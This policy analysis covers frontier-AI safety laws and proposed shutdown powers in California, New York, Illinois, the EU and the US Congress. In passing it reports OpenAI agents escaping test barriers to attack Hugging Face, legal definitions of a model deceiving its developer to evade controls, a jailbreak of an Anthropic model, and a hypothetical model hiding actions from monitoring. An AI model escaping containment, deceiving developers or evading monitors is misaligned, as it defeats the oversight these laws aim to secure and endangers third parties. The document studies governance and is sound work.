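Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on disclosure. The Senate passed it 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

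Lawmakers weakened SB 53 shortly before they passed it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, reported that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects, cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, and removed third-party audits that would have checked whether companies followed their own safety plans.

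### A published promise becomes a legal duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

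SB 53 requires such a developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, manages risks from internal use, and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law does not set the thresholds or prescribe who makes that decision.

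This gives a safety team indirect power, though how much depends on the framework's wording. Suppose the company in the Friday example has a framework that promises not to release any model whose biological safeguards have failed an expert's attack. If the lead's memo reports such a failure and the chief executive still launches on Monday, the company breaks its own framework, and the state attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. The lead can point this out on Friday, which makes the memo harder to dismiss.

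If a framework promises only that the chief executive will consider the safety team's advice before deciding, a chief executive who reads the advice and launches anyway has complied. The same would be true under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 makes it harder to conceal a failed test. A developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A chief executive who wants to launch despite a failed test therefore has to be careful about what the company tells the public.

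The company can also change the framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a natural reading, management could weaken the relevant promise, launch within days and publish its reasons up to a month after the change. An American nuclear operator, by contrast, needs the regulator's approval before it weakens its quality-assurance commitments.

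The maximum fine of one million dollars is small for companies of this size, at 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. The cap applies to each violation, so several broken promises could cost more, but the law does not specify how to count violations.

SB 53 also gives no one the power to hold a release. Companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear powers to make them change their behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A separate proposal in California would create a shutdown power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of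 SB 53 supports its objection, as it provides for no inspectors or required audits.

Supporters see the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend this approach because AI changes so quickly that a premature rule could entrench a bad policy. They also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

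### Incidents that may not count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

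The attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet this definition. It injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents did evade the barriers meant to keep them apart, but lawyers could argue over whether that was deception or just a weakness in the test environment. A reporting duty that might not cover a break-in by about 700 agents will leave out many near misses that a safety team would want a regulator to see.

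### Which employees can go to the authorities

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, even if nobody has broken the law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem.

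Whoever wrote the Friday memo would almost certainly qualify, but it is less clear who else would. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading could cover anyone working on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition too narrow and predicts that ambiguities in the law will make litigation long and expensive.

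California's general whistleblower protection still covers other employees who report a violation of law, and breaking a framework is now a violation. A marketing manager at a large developer is protected when reporting that it launched a model in breach of its framework, but not when warning that a lawful launch is dangerous. Neither rule covers contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often use them to test models.

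Protection under SB 53 also depends on who receives the disclosure. The law does not list outside AI safety organisations among the permitted recipients, so it would probably not have protected the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing information with one, even if their concerns were well founded.

SB 53 makes retaliation easier for covered employees to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can issue an order before the case ends, and an appeal does not suspend it. But the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the threat of an employee's lawsuit probably deters developers more.

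Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously within the company. They must update the employee monthly and share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused. This gives directors information that Toner and McCauley complained they lacked at OpenAI, but a quarterly report would come too late for the board to act on a launch only days away.

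### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like California before it, New York moved from banning dangerous releases to requiring developers to publish and report.

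Illinois went further on checking compliance when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws. The act adds stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reports and bars local governments from making their own AI rules. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people face imminent danger.

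From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires this. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

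An annual audit could reveal that a chief executive had ignored the framework, and the risk of discovery may deter some from doing so. But an audit alone cannot stop a launch. If a developer releases a model in February and the auditor arrives in November, customers will have had the model for nine months. The audit is also limited to whatever promises the company chose to make.

Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

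### Europe asks companies to divide up responsibility

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers a developer's internal organisation in more detail. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for them to assign responsibility for four tasks: overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and assuring the board that the system works. These tasks resemble the lines of defence that Schuett described in banks, with the board's oversight counted separately.

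METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the Code into a company policy. Under the example policy, the company would develop, release or use a model only when it deems the risk acceptable. It would run full risk assessments before a release and shorter tests during training, such as whenever the effective computing power doubles, before new teams gain access and before the model runs significant internal operations. These checkpoints would catch some dangers well before launch. METR presents the document as an illustration, not as a recommendation or a sufficient set of safeguards.

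The Code also commits companies to giving the people responsible for risk adequate resources, including staff, information and computing power. OpenAI's superalignment team lacked an enforceable promise of this kind. Companies can dispute what "adequate" means, but a regulator can at least ask them to explain. The European Commission can fine developers under the AI Act and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn, but the Code gives a developer's risk staff no such power.

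Neither the Code nor any of these laws gives a named employee a veto over a release. Legislators have so far left management to decide whether to create one in the company's framework. In California, a company that did so would have to honour the veto until it changed the framework.

### Enforceable promises may shrink

Companies have a reason to promise less when their promises are enforceable. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Code. Its older Preparedness Framework stayed in force, so the company had two sets of safety rules.

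Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stopping development in some circumstances when a model reaches a critical capability, and the campaign group found no equivalent commitment in the newer framework. The Preparedness Framework also provides for work with outside testers, whereas the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The newer framework also omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

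These differences matter because OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework. A safety employee who objects that a launch would breach the Preparedness Framework may be told that the legally binding document contains no such rule. The employee could reply that the Preparedness Framework also counts under SB 53, which defines a framework broadly as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general might also argue that a company misled the public if it publicised a safeguard it did not intend to apply. Both arguments are plausible, but it would be simpler to show that OpenAI had broken a commitment in the Frontier Governance Framework.

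OpenAI may have two documents for an innocent reason. Companies often keep internal standards stricter than the law requires, and many would hesitate to write ambitious ones if every lapse could lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI did apply its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when it paused some work on Astra. But OpenAI can abandon the stricter standards more easily, and safety staff need them most when management wants to abandon them.

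Some critics had already claimed that OpenAI breached California's law in February 2026 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own framework. OpenAI disputed this. Because the company writes the framework itself, such a dispute can depend on what it meant by an ambiguous sentence. OpenAI published the narrower framework three months after the release, but the accusation may not have influenced it, since the company also had European requirements to meet.

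A legislature could limit this problem by setting minimum contents that a company may not remove. SB 53 comes close with its list of ten subjects, but a developer satisfies most of the list by describing its approach, however weak.

### California sets standards for outside checkers

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the people who check AI companies. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). To qualify, an organisation must show that it can assess the risks of AI models and stay free of control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing organisations for reasons such as a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

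A designated organisation cannot block a release. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire one or undergo an audit before developing or deploying a model. A developer might still do so to reassure customers, or to prepare for lawsuits, since a court may treat an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but need not report what they found at particular companies.

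The companion law sets rules for auditors who check whether AI systems' internal controls meet state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before carrying out such an audit in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not assess their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the company during the previous 12 months.

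The auditor's report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards within the scope of the audit, propose remedies for failings where appropriate, and disclose any important information the auditor could not see. An outsider's signed confirmation could be valuable to a safety lead whose warnings management has ignored. But while AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company, it does not require the auditor to send it to the attorney general, publish it or wait for the company to fix anything.

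Both laws let the assessed company pay its assessor. SB 813 prohibits payment that depends on the result, and under AB 1405, reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict of interest. Neither rule removes an auditor's worry that a severe assessment will lose it next year's contract. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars the individuals involved from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

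Few people have the expertise for this work, and they move between the companies and the institutions that study them. One member of the group that wrote the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A long ban on such moves might protect independence, but it could also discourage good people from becoming auditors.

Assessors can depend on developers for computing power as well as fees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but a less cooperative developer could have made the investigation unaffordable by refusing the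 credits.

### Evaluators inside the companies and the White House Accord

An outsider who works inside a developer can see much more than an annual auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators at frontier developers and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for its competitors. According to the news agency ANI, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

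As announced, the pledges give evaluators access but no authority to hold a release. They are voluntary, and neither SB 53 nor the New York and Illinois laws require a developer to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI or Anthropic could make its pledge enforceable in California by writing it into the framework it publishes under SB 53. OpenAI's May 2026 framework would not make its pledge enforceable, because it says the company "may" seek outside input, and OpenAI could dismiss an evaluator without breaking that commitment.

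Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and examiners at large banks can report to an agency that can issue orders. An evaluator embedded in an AI developer needs to be able to report to a body with similar power, because management may ignore a warning that only the company receives. If the evaluator can also publish the warning or take it to an attorney general, the chief executive has to consider how others will respond.

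President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and Tam places it among the industry-led safeguards that the administration has preferred to mandatory rules.

The Accord gives its auditor no legal power to stop a model. A board committee is potentially stronger, because its directors could order a chief executive to delay a launch. But its power would come from a board resolution, and the board could revoke that power without breaking any law. A company that signed the Accord and then gave its committee only an advisory role would face criticism but no penalty.

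### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on what happens when companies pay their own checkers. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. The auditor reported to the state's pollution regulator, which could order a plant to close. Plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the client.

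For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some measurements to check the auditors' accuracy. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more. The remaining plants kept the old system.

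Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, while independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the improvement.

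The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with the largest reductions at the plants that had polluted most. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Under both the Illinois audits and California's verification system, the company pays the assessor and can normally choose it, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois could instead charge developers a fee, assign auditors itself at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests. But with few developers and few qualified auditors, assignments would be more predictable than in Gujarat, and a developer would soon know every auditor it might get. Repeat tests would also be harder to interpret, because two skilled teams attacking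 the same model may honestly find different weaknesses, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings.

The Gujarat auditors could not close a plant either, but their reports went to a regulator that could, which gave owners a reason to reduce pollution once the readings became accurate. Under AB 1405, an equally accurate report on an AI developer could go no further than the company that paid for it.

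## Governments seek the power to stop a model, 2024–2026

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a power over AI models sold in the European Union comparable to the power Gujarat's regulator had to close a polluting plant. The United States has no law written for stopping a model, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks. Members of Congress have since proposed several procedures for stopping a model, and California has proposed its own shutdown power.

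SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. SB 53 did not include this requirement, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they comply with an Energy Department evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

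### The European Commission can have a model withdrawn

The AI Act puts the Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of supervising general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if documents from its developer do not settle whether the developer is complying. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

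Under Article 93, the Commission may then tell the developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not set that condition for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect strong evidence for the harshest measure. The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and if the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

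These measures are formally requests, but under Article 101 of the Act the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores one. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

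EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act, so the author of the Friday memo might be able to send the failed test to the AI Office. But only the scientists' panel can issue a formal alert, and an alert does not oblige the Commission to withdraw a model. These articles also provide no emergency order that could take effect over a weekend. Withdrawal applies to models on the market, so it would be of little use against a model still in training or used only inside the company.

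### Export controls halt two Anthropic models

The American government acted much faster and with much less procedure. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. The directive also covered another model, Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

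The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export-control law, which lets the government restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Congress did not design it for judging whether a product is safe for the public. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts decisions made under it from the usual process for companies to challenge a federal agency in court.

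The directive followed another company's discovery of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, rather than a systematic evaluation. The company had told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. A *Wall Street Journal* report that Sexton cites linked the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. When the government lifted the restrictions, it did not explain why or describe what had changed to make the model safe.

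Sexton also asks whether OpenAI would have received the same treatment, since its GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War. He does not show that the dispute influenced the directive, but without published criteria for imposing or lifting the restrictions, Anthropic and its customers could not check whether it had.

Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, MeriTalk reported. Ten days later, the government stopped two models that were already on sale. It could stop them quickly because customers used them through services that Anthropic controlled. A directive could not have retrieved a model that people had already downloaded.

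An outsider's warning to the right officials had therefore achieved what a safety lead's memo cannot. A developer's own staff could also warn officials, and SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to a federal authority. But staff would have to rely on their contacts, because no official had a duty to respond.

### The American proposals side by side

On 23 July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give a cabinet secretary the power to stop a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act*.

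Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, followed on 10 November with the American AI Security Act, which would require a review before release. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development altogether, and introduced companion bills in September, according to The Standard. The News International also reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had worked with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz to draft a bill on catastrophic AI risks.

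| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Override or challenge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security Secretary | None | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day |
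| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing within the department, then a federal court | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or deployment after a substantial change | National Security Agency (NSA), through its recommendations | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Developer may deploy if the review runs late | None reported |
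| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk on the same scale as the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | None reported | Judge can refuse the request | None reported |
| Sanders–Casar bills (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Automatic for systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Congress, then a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Until the department has its staff and safety rules | None reported | Up to 20 years in prison; 10-year ban from the industry |

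None of the first four proposals gives the decision to a developer's own safety staff. The staff's influence would depend on whether they could start the process.

### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, so an order could stop a training run. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. As Sexton complains, however, the Act never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

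The Secretary can serve a provisional order that takes effect immediately, based on a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary should normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip that step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait.

The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but needs a new finding each time.

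Until there is a final order, a court can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. As with Britain's hold on suspicious payments, the government can begin with limited evidence but must justify the delay more fully the longer it lasts.

Anyone who wilfully directs a violation could be jailed for up to ten years, so a chief executive who told engineers to launch despite an order would risk prison.

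Much would depend on how "imminent" is interpreted. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the deaths might be months away. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, that test would work better than Sweden's test of immediate danger. A developer would probably argue for a narrower reading that requires the harm itself to be close.

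The Secretary needs no referral to act, so in principle a safety lead could prompt an order with a letter. The bill also lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" through a confidential channel, but officials must review only the reports that come from developers. A failed test like the one in the Friday memo would not count as an incident, because nobody had stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm.

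The lead would do better to go to the outside assessor, a licensed "independent verification organization" that very large developers would have to hire and give access to their staff and records. If the assessor determined that a model failed the bill's safety standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The lead could supply the evidence on Friday, but the 72 hours would start only once the assessor had made that determination.

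For less urgent problems, the bill would create an accept-or-explain duty. The assessor would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The assessor would then sign an opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the government. The bill's annual compliance audit would also have to examine how the company designates and empowers the senior staff who carry out its safety framework, so the auditor's report might show whether management habitually ignored a safety lead.

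The FRONTIER Act does not protect employees who speak to the assessor or the government. Obernolte introduced a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but no committee had voted on changes to it by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another weakness. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but it establishes the position in its list of definitions, and no section sets up an office or authorises a general budget. To assess an emergency referral within days, officials would need technical staff already in place.

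### NSA recommendations that lapse if late

The American AI Security Act comes closest to making safety recommendations binding. Developers would have to give the NSA, the federal electronic intelligence agency, access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model.

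As an exception, the developer may deploy if the government does not finish the review within the prescribed period. Britain's rule on suspicious payments has a similar default, but an NSA team might need weeks to work out what a new model can do. A developer could also delay the review by answering questions late, unless the rules paused the period while the team waited for answers.

OpenAI proposed a weaker arrangement in June 2026. Its blueprint for a federal law would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the evaluation was late. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement binds only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million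 and called it too small for systematic assessment.

A deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides. Congress could keep the deadline but replace the automatic permission that follows a late review with a short extension by a named official, who would then be responsible for the delay.

Every covered release would trigger the NSA review, so safety staff would not need to request one. They could influence it through the test results the company has to submit. If they found the pathogen problem during the review, the NSA could recommend a repair before launch. But if they found it after the review ended, the bill as reported offers no obvious way to reopen the review unless the company substantially modified the model.

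### An evaluator's report that leads to a judge

Anthropic's draft bill would give a court the final decision on whether to halt a model. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found that one of the listed risks was imminent would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

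A judge does not answer to the president, so this arrangement would protect Anthropic from a repeat of June better than one that let a cabinet secretary issue the order. It would also add a step, and Baker Botts describes no deadline for the department to file a case or for the judge to rule. The 72-hour limit covers only the evaluator's report. Courts can issue emergency orders within a day, but a judge would need persuasive evidence from people who understood the test.

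The company's safety staff could not go to the judge themselves. They could give their findings to the evaluator, and the draft includes protection for whistleblowers. An evaluator who agreed with them would have to report it, whatever management wanted. The staff could therefore start the process, but either the evaluator or the department could stop it. As under California's SB 813, the developer could pay the evaluator, but the payment could not depend on the result.

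The News International called the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion high, and noted that the company that wrote the draft would be among those it regulated. Baker Botts adds that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. But the government could act on a foreseeable risk of such damage. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

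### Incidents during testing do not count

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large operators to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. The Homeland Security Secretary could issue an emergency order for a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

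A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since a good test often provokes the behaviour that the bill treats as dangerous, and a company might test less if provoking that behaviour could lead to a shutdown.

But TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill. That attack began during an OpenAI evaluation. A lawyer for the government could argue that the evaluation stopped being red-teaming once the agents escaped onto the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the bill doesn't attach that condition to "other structured testing." The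 bill covers technology that a company offers to others, but Broadband Breakfast noted that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

Congress could close this gap by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. An agent that reached someone else's computers would then count, whatever its developer was testing for.

The safety lead could not use this power on Friday because the jailbreak happened in a test and the model was not yet on sale. If staff later discovered that a released model was hiding its actions from the monitoring system, the company would have 15 days to report it as a covered incident. The bill places that duty on the company and gives employees no reporting channel of their own, so management could still withhold the finding, at the risk of a fine of up to $2 million a day.

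### A pause that nobody has to trigger

The Sanders–Casar bills would stop advanced development by law, so safety staff would not have to persuade anyone to stop it. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. The bills would also ban artificial superintelligence, which they define to include systems that surpass people across most fields of thinking.

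This removes the problem of a chief executive ignoring a warning, but it has serious drawbacks. The pause would apply equally to models with and without a known danger. Its length would depend on how quickly the government hired people, so an administration that opposed the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one that opposed the pause might declare the department ready too soon. A ban on modifying models could also stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a flaw, unless an exception applied.

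### California's proposal and the ban on state rules

On 18 November 2026, two days after California sued OpenAI, Governor Newsom's office published recommendations for stronger state law. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

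California's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with advice from four outside experts. The legislature would still have to write the shutdown power into law and decide what would trigger it, what time limits would apply and what right the company would have to challenge an order. Those choices would determine whether the state had a quick remedy for emergencies or another power like the June directive.

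Congress might also forbid parts of the plan. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, released in June 2026, would have overridden state rules for three years, and that the House Democratic commission on AI declined to support it. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would bar states indefinitely from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

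A state shutdown order does not clearly fall within any of those three subjects, so California could argue that its emergency power would survive. Its requirements for independent testing and expanded incident reports probably would not. The state might then have the authority to stop a model but lack the information to decide when to do so.

Khan warned, in discussing OpenAI's blueprint, that Congress could override working state laws before a federal system was ready. The FRONTIER Act has this defect because it does not delay its ban on state rules, but gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish and follow a federal framework. During that period, a safety lead in California might be unable to rely on SB 53's requirement that a company keep its published promises.

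A single national rule would still help companies that now face several similar state laws. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list subjects that a safety framework must cover, but the FRONTIER Act would also require the new Under Secretary to set minimum requirements by regulation. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a compromise under which federal law would override only weaker state rules. Lieu also wants a federal minimum that states may exceed.

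### Who should hold a veto

Sexton supports mandatory vetting but worries about giving the executive branch authority over releases, because this or a later administration could use it for reasons other than safety. The June directive makes that concern more than theoretical. He wants any decision to block a model to be open to scrutiny, time-limited and as reversible as possible.

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that staff at the federal testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre was meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). An informal reporting line gives developers a reason to doubt that findings against them are purely technical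 and the public a reason to doubt favourable ones, though it does not prove that anyone changed a test result.

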